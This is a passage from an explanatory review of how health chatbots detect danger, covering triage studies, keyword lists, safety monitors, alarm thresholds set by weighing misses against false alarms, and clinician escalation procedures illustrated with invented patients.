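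According to Health Tech World, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but said that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company keeps updating the model. The objection has some merit, because the test made ChatGPT Health pick a letter and didn't allow it to ask questions, whereas a good triage nurse would ask questions first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used one version of each case, without the comments from friends. On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on the format:

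| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style of wording, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35% |
| Patient's own style of wording, free answer | 50% |

The free answers scored worst, but with the patient's style of wording, every free answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to see a doctor the same day. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scoring counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed 23 of the free answers rated 20 as safe. That physician also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department at once.

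This replication makes the 52% a weaker measure of how dangerous such chatbots are. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the team couldn't test it; OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. Free-text answers also carry a risk when the advice depends on something the patient has to check or report, as 60% did by a rough keyword count. For example, advice to phone the ward if her temperature passes 38 °C doesn't help Ana if she has no thermometer and the chatbot doesn't ask whether she has one. Neither study let the patient reply to the chatbot.

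Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Physicians scored the clearest recommendation in each answer and ignored advice that depended on symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned, so some of these failures may again be sensible conditional plans. When the team repeated the questions some days later, 6% of ChatGPT-5.5's pairs of answers and 15% of Grok's differed enough to change what a patient would do, so a chatbot that responds safely to a dangerous message in one test may not do so the next time.

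All of these tests give the model the important facts in one message, so they measure whether it recognizes danger but barely test whether it can draw those facts out of a patient. A simulated patient who holds back tests both. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes 90 conversations between simulated users and general-purpose chatbots. The users ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk, and from guarded to open about it. Three clinicians rated every conversation.

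### Keyword rules

The oldest way to recognise danger automatically is to compare each message with a list of words and raise a flag if any match. The check takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time, and staff can see which word triggered the flag.

A keyword list doesn't account for grammar, so it flags "I have never thought about suicide". A developer can tell the code to ignore "suicide" after "not" or "never", but it will then also ignore "I could not stop thinking about suicide last night". Euphemisms are a worse problem, because the developer has to anticipate each one and add it to the list. Daniel's remark that his family would cope better without him contains no word that anyone would put on a list.

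Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, tested a broad word list in an American telehealth service where patients write to their clinicians. Of 102,471 messages in October 2022, about one in 180 involved a crisis, meaning suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm or domestic violence. The list flagged 9,795 messages with a sensitivity of 99.3%, but only 5.7% of those messages were real crises. The team therefore added a second stage, a statistical model trained on 721 labelled messages. With both stages, 66% of the flagged messages were real crises, and sensitivity fell to 97.5%.

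The four crisis messages that the list missed included the phrases "tired of being alive" and "not exist". In another breakdown in the same paper, 28 of the discarded messages were crises, which would make the list's sensitivity about 95%. Either way, a broad list worked better than one would expect from such a crude method, perhaps because people tend to be direct when they write to their own clinician for help.

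The system brought a crisis message to a specialist in 8 to 13 minutes on a typical day, down from more than nine hours when messages sat in a clinician's inbox. Almost all of the 8 to 13 minutes passed before the flag reached the specialists' channel, and they usually responded within a minute. A monitor for a chatbot has to be faster, because a chatbot replies in seconds and Daniel could finish his interview and put his phone away in ten minutes.

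### Instructions in the chatbot's own prompt

A developer can also have the chatbot's LLM watch for danger by adding instructions to its prompt, the standing text that tells it how to behave. For example, if a patient reports shivering or fever within two weeks of chemotherapy, the prompt might require the chatbot to ask for a temperature, tell the patient to phone the ward and end the routine questions. The LLM processes this instruction together with the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so it can handle negation, many euphemisms and a detail from ten messages earlier. This approach also avoids the delay of a separate check.

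Small changes to a model's instructions can affect its answers a good deal. In a single run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level in 90% of the 60 cases, compared with 74% to 87% in the other formats.

The weakness of this method is that one model has to work through the form, keep the tone friendly and check for signs of danger. If it misreads Daniel's answer, it also writes the wrong reply. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which prompts told models how to respond to suicide risk. Reviewers still rated more than a third of the responses inappropriate, mainly because the models gave too little weight to the context and underestimated the severity. A prompt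 also leaves no record of what the model detected unless the developer has the model produce a flag along with its reply.

### A separate safety monitor

A safety monitor is a separate program or model that checks messages for danger during the conversation. Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for the health company Sword Health, built one with three parts. A small, fast classifier reads each new message and all the earlier ones, then labels the new message safe, self-harm or harm to others. If it flags a risk, a slower LLM checks whether the risk is real or, for example, a figure of speech or a memory of something long past. If the LLM confirms the risk, the monitor adds a crisis protocol to the chatbot's instructions before the next reply.

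Monitors need special training because talking about pain is normal in mental health care. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose safeguards often fail to tell such disclosures from real crises. The fast classifier is based on this work.

The second check removes most of the false alarms and misses few additional dangers. On a set of single messages written by people, Areias and colleagues found that it raised specificity from 90.0% to 98.4% and lowered sensitivity from 88.8% to 87.7%. At those rates, it would leave 16 false flags instead of 100 in every 1,000 harmless messages, but miss about one more in every 100 dangerous messages.

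The team then tested the whole monitor on 400 simulated conversations, which psychologists labelled message by message. It flagged 92% of the conversations that contained a risk and left 85% of the safe ones alone. For individual messages, sensitivity was only 57%. Part of the gap comes from late flags. Of 264 dangerous conversations, the monitor raised its first flag:

- at the same message as the psychologists in 55%
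- earlier in 2%
- one message later in 14%
- two or more messages later in 21%

The monitor never flagged the remaining 8%. In conversations where at least two psychologists saw a risk, they placed its start at the same message only 61% of the time, so some of the monitor's lateness is a matter of opinion. A late flag is still a problem, because the chatbot has already answered the patient as if nothing were wrong.

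The psychologists were more likely to approve of the chatbot's response to danger when the monitor was on. The team estimated that the share of proper responses rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, with wide margins of error. Areias and colleagues call these responses escalation, but they are signposting, because the chatbot only asked about the risk and offered crisis resources, and no human learned of the danger. The chatbots used for comparison had no crisis protocol at all, so the study can't show whether the same protocol would have worked as well if it had been in the prompt from the start.

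A monitor also takes time. If the chatbot waits for the monitor's result before replying, the patient waits for the fast classifier after every message and for the slower model after suspicious ones. If the chatbot and the monitor run in parallel, the chatbot may reply before the result arrives. A reasonable compromise is to hold back the reply only when the fast classifier has flagged the message, so that most patients notice no delay. The length of that pause is unclear because Areias and colleagues left response time for later work.

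Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, has a monitor that runs alongside the chatbot. A fast model flags possible suicide or self-harm, and if an LLM confirms the flag, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot is also trained to handle risk independently of the monitor. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to help check 20,000 real conversations and found 80 with suicidal or self-harm content that the monitor had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them, but not in the other three, which concerned self-harm.

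This is good evidence for having two detectors, although it comes largely from the company's own staff and covers only users who had agreed to share their data. One conversation shows why the second detector helped. A user explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of risk, then later wrote only in that code. The monitor didn't react, but the chatbot connected the symbols with the earlier explanation and offered help. A monitor that looks only for dangerous wording will miss such a message, so it needs access to the earlier conversation as well as the latest message.

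Another design makes the monitor's reasoning easier to inspect. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to answer 16 factual questions about a patient's message and the chatbot's reply, such as whether the reply contained a crisis resource. Ordinary code then applied four safety rules that two trainee clinical psychologists had settled on. If a flag is wrong, staff can see which fact or rule caused it. When the researchers gave the same rules to Llama 3.3 70B as an LLM judge, it called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already had one. When the same model answered the factual questions instead, it correctly found the resource in 54 of those 55.

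The judge was better at telling whether there was a crisis, with a false alarm rate of 28%, compared with 48% for the rules. The rules treat any fact the LLM can't determine as dangerous, which is cautious but causes more false alarms. They apply to one message and one reply at a time, so they could miss a danger that Daniel reveals in pieces over an evening.

### Other languages, carers and physical symptoms

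Most of this work is on English text. An English word list will miss what a patient says after switching to Polish to describe something frightening, and a translated list can still miss local euphemisms. LLMs handle other languages better, but a clinic can't assume that a sensitivity measured in English will hold for them. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) provides test material for Chinese, with 13,312 annotated passages from group chats involving 1,406 people. The messages are short and fragmented, and a suicidal meaning is often clear only from the surrounding messages. However, because several people write in a group chat, the material only partly resembles a patient's conversation with a chatbot.

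The person typing may not be the patient. Suppose Ana's daughter takes over the phone and writes, "Mum says she's fine, but she's shaking and doesn't know what day it is." A word list that includes "shaking" would catch this, but a chatbot that expects Ana's own account might record that she feels fine. If the next message is "I can't go on like this", the monitor may attach a suicide flag to Ana's record when her exhausted daughter is the one who needs help. A change of speaker can also alter the case. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an LLM rewrite their cases in a patient's words, the physician who checked them rejected one because the LLM had made a relative the narrator. A chatbot can ask at the start who is typing, and ask again if the messages begin to refer to the patient in the third person.

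The biggest gap in monitoring for health-data chatbots is physical illness. The monitors of Areias and colleagues and of Ash look for self-harm or violence. *Between Help and Harm* sorts messages into six kinds of crisis, which also include severe anxiety, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risky behaviour. Ana's shivering fits none of these categories, so a monitor of this kind would label her message safe, which would be correct under its definitions.

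Physical danger signs also depend more on who the patient is. "I was shivery last night" is a minor complaint from most people but an emergency from someone nine days after chemotherapy. Even a monitor that reads the whole conversation can't tell the difference if the patient never mentions her treatment. It would need the date of her last chemotherapy from her medical record and a rule from her oncology team about what to look for in the following days.

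## Setting the alarm threshold

A safety monitor usually gives each message or conversation a score for how likely it is to be dangerous, and raises a flag when the score is above a chosen alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also flags more harmless conversations. When danger is rare, most flags will be false alarms even if the monitor is good.

### Why most flags are false

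Suppose a hospital's chatbot holds 100,000 conversations in a year, of which 200 are dangerous. Its monitor has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 190 of the 200 dangerous conversations, along with 5% of the 99,800 harmless ones, or 4,990 more. A nurse who opens all 5,180 flagged conversations will find danger in 190 of them, or 3.7%.

This 3.7% is the monitor's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous. It depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are dangerous (0.2% here):

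positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Raising the monitor's specificity improves its positive predictive value much more than raising its sensitivity. If the monitor caught all 200 dangers, the positive predictive value would rise only to 3.9%. At 99.5% specificity, the monitor would raise 499 false alarms instead of 4,990, and 27.6% of its flags would be correct.

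Knowing more about the patient can help just as much. Suppose the monitor can see which patients had chemotherapy in the past two weeks, as Ana did, and 2% of their conversations are dangerous. In 1,000 such conversations, the original monitor with 95% specificity would flag 19 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, so 28% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a related method, in which ChatGPT uses short notes about safety concerns from a user's earlier conversations. With these notes, ChatGPT responded safely more often in OpenAI's tests of dangerous scenarios. For ordinary chats, OpenAI reports only that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes, not how many false alarms occurred.

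Published figures, like the *MATRIX* results, often look better than a clinic's own would because dangerous messages are much more common in the test sets than in practice. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that 87.5% of suicide-risk flags were correct (the positive predictive value), but about 14% of the test cases involved suicide. If only 0.2% did, about 8% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity (96.7%) and specificity (97.8%). In *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*, 98% of flags were correct, but 104 of the 178 test messages were crises. If 0.2% of messages were crises, about 5% of flags would be correct, though this is a rough estimate because the test had only 74 harmless messages.

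A test can also make a detector look worse than it is. Swaminathan and colleagues first tested their crisis detector on a set with added messages from the week before a crisis. Its specificity was 12% on that set, compared with 97% in routine use. They think the harmless messages in the first test were unusually hard to tell from crises. A clinic therefore has to test its detector on its own patients' conversations.

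### How often danger occurs

The 0.2% base rate is invented, but published figures are similar in size. The best known come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025).

| Source | What was counted | Definition of danger | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users active in a given week | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
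| OpenAI | Messages | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| Swaminathan and colleagues | Messages from telehealth patients | Suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm or domestic violence | 0.55% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash | Suicidal or self-harm content | 1.0% |

These figures aren't interchangeable, because the example requires a share of conversations and OpenAI doesn't give one. The 1.0% for Ash comes from six conversations in a random sample of 600, so the true share could be from about 0.4% to 2.2%.

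Measuring a base rate requires a detector, which also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, the measured rate would be 0.1% even if no message were dangerous, twice the 0.05% that OpenAI reports. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change substantially. All four figures concern mental health or violence, so they don't indicate how often a patient like Ana reports a physical danger sign.

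### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A clinic can calculate a threshold if it can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a conversation is dangerous, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. These costs include suffering and staff time as well as money. If the monitor flags the conversation, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the better choice when

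(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose Ana's oncology team decides that missing a serious infection is 200 times worse than phoning a patient who turns out to be well. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. If the monitor estimates a 3% probability that Ana has a serious infection, the expected loss is 0.97 for flagging her message and 6 (0.03 × 200) for ignoring it, counting an unnecessary call as 1, so a nurse should phone. If someone who hasn't had chemotherapy sent the same message, the probability might be 0.1%, which is below the threshold, and the nurse would not phone.

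Swaminathan and colleagues used this rule at the telehealth company Cerebral. They asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After a discussion, the group settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%, but the threshold in use was 1%. The rule works only if a model's scores are well calibrated, meaning that about five in every 100 messages with a score of 5% are crises. Cerebral's model was not well calibrated, which probably explains why the threshold in use was lower.

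Weighing missed dangers against false alarms also shows whether a monitor is better than none. With Cerebral's ratio of 20 to 1, each missed danger counts as 20 false alarms, so missing all 200 dangers in the hospital example would count as 4,000. The monitor with 95% specificity would miss ten dangers (counted as 200 false alarms) and raise 4,990 false alarms, for a total of 5,190, so at that threshold it would be worse than no monitor. The total for the monitor with 99.5% specificity would be only 699.

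The calculation assumes that every flag leads to help and that the thousandth false alarm is no worse than the first. Both assumptions fail if repeated false alarms lead staff to stop reading the flags.

### What a false alarm costs

The usual argument for a low threshold is that a missed emergency is far worse than a false alarm. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes an LLM judge for mental health conversations, says a false positive requires only "a second look" from a human. This is fair if a flag only sends a transcript to a reader, but in many systems a flag triggers other actions as well.

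False alarms can harm patients. If Daniel, who has depression, mentions his brother's suicide ten years ago and the chatbot breaks off the interview to give him a crisis line number, he might never say that he has stopped taking his tablets. A false alarm about infection might send Ana, who has hardly any white blood cells, to a crowded emergency department where she could catch one. A patient who finds the police at the door after using a figure of speech may answer "fine" every week from then on, so the monitor will miss later dangers.

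There is little evidence on how common these harms are. Stamatis and colleagues call for studies of how safety interventions affect people's engagement and willingness to seek help. The chatbot Ash avoids some interruptions because it can continue the conversation while the crisis banner is on screen.

Some false alarms also turn out to be justified. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* describes a model that rated the risk in text conversations with crisis counsellors. Its false positive rate was 7.1%, but when the researchers read the false positives, they found real signs of higher risk in many of them. The model also missed 38% of the high-risk conversations.

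A missed emergency is worse than any single false alarm, but a clinic has to compare it with all the false alarms needed to avoid it. In the hospital example, the first monitor raises 26 false alarms for every danger it finds, and the second raises fewer than three. Most clinicians would accept three false alarms to find one patient in danger. Many would accept 26 if each took a minute to check, but few would if each sent an ambulance.

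A system can fail to send alerts even when the company says it accepts false alarms. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and can notify them of possible self-harm after a specialised team has reviewed the case. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that the company preferred to alert parents and accept occasional false alarms. A year later, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts.

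According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The testers said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that the only accounts to trigger alerts had built up weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI's explanation would mean that families have no alerts for several hours after switching the system on. If the testers are right, the effective threshold is much higher than parents would expect.

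### Alert load in symptom questionnaires

When most alarms are false, staff begin to skim or ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Hospitals faced heavy alert loads before LLMs because electronic symptom questionnaires also send alerts.

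In *Adherence to Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring and Subsequent Clinical Interventions*, Lehmann, de Ligt and colleagues (2023) followed 39 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at a hospital in Innsbruck. Patients rated their symptoms online every week, and for most questions an answer of "quite a bit" or "very much" sent an alert to a specialist nurse. Only 12% of answers crossed the threshold, but each questionnaire had about 14 answers, and 46.4% of the 1,041 questionnaires triggered at least one alert. A clinic that adds questions will get more alerts even if it keeps the same thresholds.

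Of the 1,758 alerts, the nurse recorded 31% as symptoms the team already knew about and handled another 20% by giving advice over the phone. Referrals to a doctor or other specialist followed 5%, and unplanned emergency visits followed seven alerts (0.4%). The positive predictive value is therefore 0.4% if only emergencies count, and much higher if a useful phone call counts too. Symptom reports also led the hospital to order further tests, which showed that two patients' cancer had returned.

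The nurse documented no response to 36.6% of alerts. For breathlessness, which can be a sign of pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, the figure was 51.8% (58 of 112). Informal interviews afterwards revealed that some alerts had been discussed with the patient but not written down. In other cases the nurse hadn't known what to do, mostly when the alert was about emotional distress. Lehmann and colleagues don't say how many of the 58 breathlessness alerts belonged to each group, so nobody can tell from the records whether the breathlessness threshold was too low or patients went without help.

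Cerebral made responses easier to record by putting two buttons under each flagged message, which its crisis specialists used to mark the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. Swaminathan and colleagues used these marks to calculate the positive predictive value every day, and it ranged from 48% to 85% over the month. A clinic needs a record like this to tell whether its threshold is right.

In Innsbruck, only three of 800 answers about fever crossed the alert threshold, and the nurse documented a response to all three. A chatbot that asked patients like Ana about fever every evening would probably add little to the nurses' work, so a low threshold for fever makes sense even if the clinic raises the one for tiredness.

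Alerts were also common in the SMART-PRO study in Japan. In *Feasibility of weekly patient-reported symptom monitoring using patients' own smartphones* (2026), Sugawara, Kobayashi and colleagues asked 28 outpatients on chemotherapy to answer 35 questions a week for 12 weeks. A score of 3 or 4 on a 0-to-4 scale triggered an alert, as did any "yes" to a yes-or-no question. Numbness and tingling triggered alerts in 24.1% of completed questionnaires, rash in 22.3% and pain in 19.6%.

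In Innsbruck, rash crossed the alert threshold in only 2.2% of answers. The patients there had different cancers and took different drugs from the Japanese patients, but the difference in thresholds probably also mattered. Any rash triggered an alert in Japan, while a patient in Innsbruck had to be bothered by it "quite a bit".

Sugawara and colleagues found that doctors didn't routinely use the reports. The system placed each weekly report in a secure hospital folder on Friday, and doctors had to look it up when they saw the patient. Alert fatigue may therefore not be the reason, and a better threshold wouldn't have removed the need to look up the reports.

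### Who should set the costs

Cerebral's six advisers included no patients, and the survey covered only the work of reviewing false alarms. False alarms also harm patients, for example through a frightening phone call, an unnecessary night in hospital or a loss of privacy. Business leaders have their own interest in the threshold because the company pays the reviewers and may be sued over a missed case.

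Patients would probably choose different thresholds from staff, though not always lower ones. In Innsbruck, 55% of the patients who returned a questionnaire said the follow-up calls made them feel "quite a bit" or "very much" more secure. A call the clinic counts as a false alarm may be welcome to someone with cancer. *Patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) programs for monitoring symptoms* (Lambert, Soldera and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 programmes for patients on immunotherapy, which turns the immune system against cancer. In focus groups from one Danish trial, clinicians considered the symptoms less severe than patients did. If that is typical, clinicians who set the threshold alone will set it too high for many patients.

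Some patients may want a higher threshold for suicidal thoughts, especially if a flag could lead to a police visit or a hospital stay against their will. Daniel might accept a call from his own nurse but not a visit from a stranger. A clinic could ask patients like him about this when they are well, before they start using the chatbot. It should also write down the ratio it chooses so that patients and staff can see and challenge it.

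Teams sometimes set the threshold according to how many conversations their clinicians can review. Stamatis and colleagues ran an LLM judge four times on each Ash conversation they checked. In the first batch of 10,000, one flag was enough to send a conversation to clinicians, unless Ash's own monitor had already caught it. Clinicians read 276 conversations and found 231 harmless. They couldn't keep up with this volume, so the team required three flags in the second batch. Clinicians then read 68 conversations, of which 33 were harmless. The team had some evidence that the change was safe, because reviewers had checked the 318 first-batch conversations with only one or two flags and found none in which a person at risk had gone without crisis resources. If they had found several, the clinic would have needed more reviewers instead of a higher threshold.

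Changing the model can also unintentionally shift the threshold. In *aipsy-judge*, three LLMs checked the same 3,000 items for a crisis. Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The models mostly agreed about which items were crises, but a clinic that switched from GPT-5 to Claude could still get about 50% more flags.

### Tiered thresholds

A clinic doesn't have to choose a single threshold. It can set a low one for actions that cost little and higher ones for actions that cost more. The cost rule gives a threshold for each action. With invented costs for Ana's shivering, they might be:

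| Action | How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Act if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asks for her temperature | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| A nurse phones her | 200 | 0.5% |
| The hospital sends an ambulance | 20 | 4.8% |

At a probability of 3%, the chatbot would ask for Ana's temperature and a nurse would phone her, but no ambulance would come. The table simplifies the choice by comparing each action with doing nothing. An ambulance should be compared with a phone call, which already brings much of the benefit, so the ambulance threshold should be higher than 4.8%.

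The first step also gives the monitor better information. A temperature of 39 °C would justify urgent care. A normal reading would lower the probability, but not to zero, because Ana took paracetamol, which can hide a fever.

Several cancer programmes already use tiers. In a Chinese trial with 278 patients that Lambert and colleagues describe, an app sent automatic advice for mild side effects, alerted clinicians to severe ones and told patients with serious ones to go to the emergency department. Patients who used the app had fewer severe side effects and fewer emergency visits than patients with traditional follow-up. The trial didn't compare tiers with a single threshold, so the tiers may not explain the result. In the European eSMART trial, which Lehmann and colleagues discuss, staff had eight hours to deal with mild to moderate symptoms and 30 minutes for emergencies. A hospital can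 promise a response within 30 minutes only if few alerts reach the top tier.

The bottom tier is the weak point because patients there get automatic advice and no clinician learns of their symptoms. Lambert and colleagues warn that a minor change in symptoms during immunotherapy is sometimes the first sign of a severe reaction. A system that assesses each report separately could send such a patient the same advice about mild diarrhoea every week while the condition gets worse. One remedy is to move a patient up a tier when a mild symptom persists or worsens, even if no single answer crosses the higher threshold.

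## Escalation to a clinician

A flag protects a patient only if someone acts on it. When the danger is serious, a clinician has to find out in time, contact the patient and decide what to do. The crisis procedure in some chatbots only displays a phone number, without involving a clinician.

### Signposting, escalation and handoff

Signposting shows the patient where to get help without alerting anyone else. A banner with a crisis number and a button that dials it are both signposting, because nobody else learns of the danger unless the patient calls. Escalation alerts a responsible person, who then has to act. In a handoff, a human takes over the conversation or the patient's care from the chatbot.

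Suppose Daniel, who has depression, tells a chatbot that he has been saving up tablets. If the chatbot only displays a crisis number, Daniel has to take the hardest step, making the call, and he may be too hopeless to do it. If he puts his phone away instead, his clinic learns nothing. If the chatbot also alerts a nurse on duty, she can phone him whether or not he asks for help. The handoff is complete once he answers and she takes charge of his care.

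Signposting is still worth doing because it needs no staff and reaches the patient within seconds. It is the most common crisis response in the studies covered by *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026). Several of those studies described no detailed crisis procedure, only general instructions to seek help elsewhere.

A system can also appear to escalate a concern without informing anyone, for example by sending a message about a patient to an inbox that nobody opens until Monday.

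### The escalation sequence

Ruth, an invented patient, is 64 and had a knee replacement twelve days ago. At 23:40 she tells the hospital's follow-up chatbot that her calf has been sore all day and that she was out of breath after walking to the bathroom. She may have a pulmonary embolism, in which part of a blood clot, often from the leg, breaks off and lodges in the lung. It can kill within hours. The surgical clinic closed at 18:00 and reopens at 08:00.

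A complete escalation has eight steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Calf pain and breathlessness soon after surgery match a rule that Ruth's surgical team wrote. |
| Urgency level | The rule puts her in the top level, which requires a clinician to respond within minutes. |
| Choice of recipient | The system picks the hospital's on-call nurse, because nobody reads the clinic's inbox at night. |
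| Words to the patient | The chatbot immediately tells Ruth to call an ambulance and adds that staff will try to phone her. |
| Information for the clinician | The nurse's phone sounds an alarm and shows a short summary. |
| Acknowledgement | The nurse has three minutes to accept the case but is busy with another patient. |
| Fallback | At 23:43 the system alerts the on-call surgical doctor, who accepts within a minute and phones Ruth. |
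| Recorded outcome | Ruth hasn't called an ambulance, so the doctor sends one. A scan shows a clot, and the doctor adds this to the alert's record. |

A sore calf is common after a knee replacement, so a rule about calf pain alone would flag many patients who are recovering normally. The rule has to combine both symptoms with the date of the operation. The chatbot could ask Ruth about chest pain or swelling, but no answer would make it safe for her to wait until morning, so it should escalate first and leave those questions to the doctor.

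The urgency level sets the time limits for the later steps. Slight redness around Ruth's wound could wait until the clinic opens, and poor sleep until her next appointment. The alert should go to whoever is on duty rather than to a named person, because Ruth's own surgeon is probably asleep.

Ruth may talk herself out of calling an ambulance, so the chatbot has to be direct. It could write, "Calf pain with breathlessness after an operation can mean a blood clot in the lung. Please call an ambulance now. Hospital staff will also try to phone you." This gives her a reason to call without claiming to diagnose her, and "try" avoids promising a phone call that may not come.

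The doctor needs Ruth's phone number, her current address, the date and type of operation, her medicines, her exact words and the chatbot's advice. The summary should also list what the chatbot didn't ask, such as whether she has chest pain, so that the doctor knows to ask.

An alert should count as acknowledged only when a clinician has accepted responsibility for the patient. A delivery receipt shows only that the message arrived, and a nurse can open an alert and then be called away to another patient. Until someone accepts, the system has to keep trying other people, ending with a desk that is staffed all night, such as the hospital switchboard. If nobody accepts, the chatbot should tell the patient, who may otherwise keep waiting for a call.

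If Ruth didn't answer, the doctor would ring again, phone her emergency contact and send an ambulance to her address. *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers* describes a support service with a written rule to make up to three attempts within three days to reach health workers who reported suicidal thoughts. Three days would be far too long for Ruth, so each urgency level needs its own time limit.

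The final record should include what happened to Ruth as well as when someone closed the alert. If the scan had found no clot, the hospital could count the alert as false when it next reviewed the rule. If Ruth had reached hospital too late, staff could use the recorded times to find which step was slow.

### A cancer hospital's alerts

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had most of these steps in place before LLM chatbots existed. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* (Strachna, Asan and Stetson, 2022) examined the hospital's alerts from September 2016 to January 2021. The hospital built the system, and its staff took part in the evaluation.

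Patients filled in fixed questionnaires at home, for example during the ten days after day surgery. The alert rules could combine several answers and account for the operation and how long ago it took place. When an answer crossed the threshold, a pop-up advised the patient to phone the doctor's office if they were worried about the symptom getting worse. At the same time, the system sent a message to the care team's shared inbox, with severe symptoms in red and moderate ones in yellow. Staff could reply, phone the patient, flag the message for a senior colleague or pass it to another team.

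Eight questionnaires used alerts. Patients completed them 470,841 times and triggered 36,838 alerts (7.8%), which 501 staff members handled. They flagged 16.7% of the alerts for a colleague to review and reassigned 4.4% to other teams, often at a site closer to the patient's latest treatment. Response times depended heavily on when the alert arrived:

| Arrival | Median response, all alerts | Median response, red alerts |
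|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday, 8:00 to 18:00 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Weeknights | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Friday 18:00 to Monday 8:00 | 22 hours | 21 hours |

About 44% of red alerts arrived at night or over the weekend. If Ruth's message had been a typical red alert, staff would have responded at about 01:40 on Wednesday. If she had written at 23:40 on a Friday, they would have responded at about 20:40 on Saturday. Only one programme had staff who read messages at weekends. The others told patients that nobody watched the inbox outside working hours and that they should phone their doctor about urgent symptoms, so for many hours of the week these programmes could only direct patients to other care.

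The response times are imperfect because they run until a staff member last updated the message. A nurse who phoned a patient within minutes but finished the paperwork the next day would look slow. For alerts that arrived in working hours, the standard deviation was 185 hours, so at least one alert must have been last updated more than two weeks after it arrived.

Staff copied 57% of red alerts into the patient's clinical record, compared with 28% of alerts that had no colour label. Strachna and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians agreed with the thresholds. But staff saw the colour before they decided what to document, so the label may have influenced them. They marked another 15% of red alerts (695) as complete without a reply or a note. They may have phoned some of these patients, but the message status doesn't show it.

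The study also reports no patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the alerts prevented any harm. Patients completed only 37% of the questionnaires the hospital assigned, and a patient too ill to answer triggers no alert. A follow-up system therefore also needs a rule for when patients don't answer, at least during a dangerous period such as Ruth's first weeks after surgery.

Studies of LLM chatbots for cancer patients haven't yet produced evidence on this scale. The eight studies that Jeong and colleagues reviewed often reported little or nothing about safety risks and how to reduce them.

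### Safety contacts in the Therabot trial

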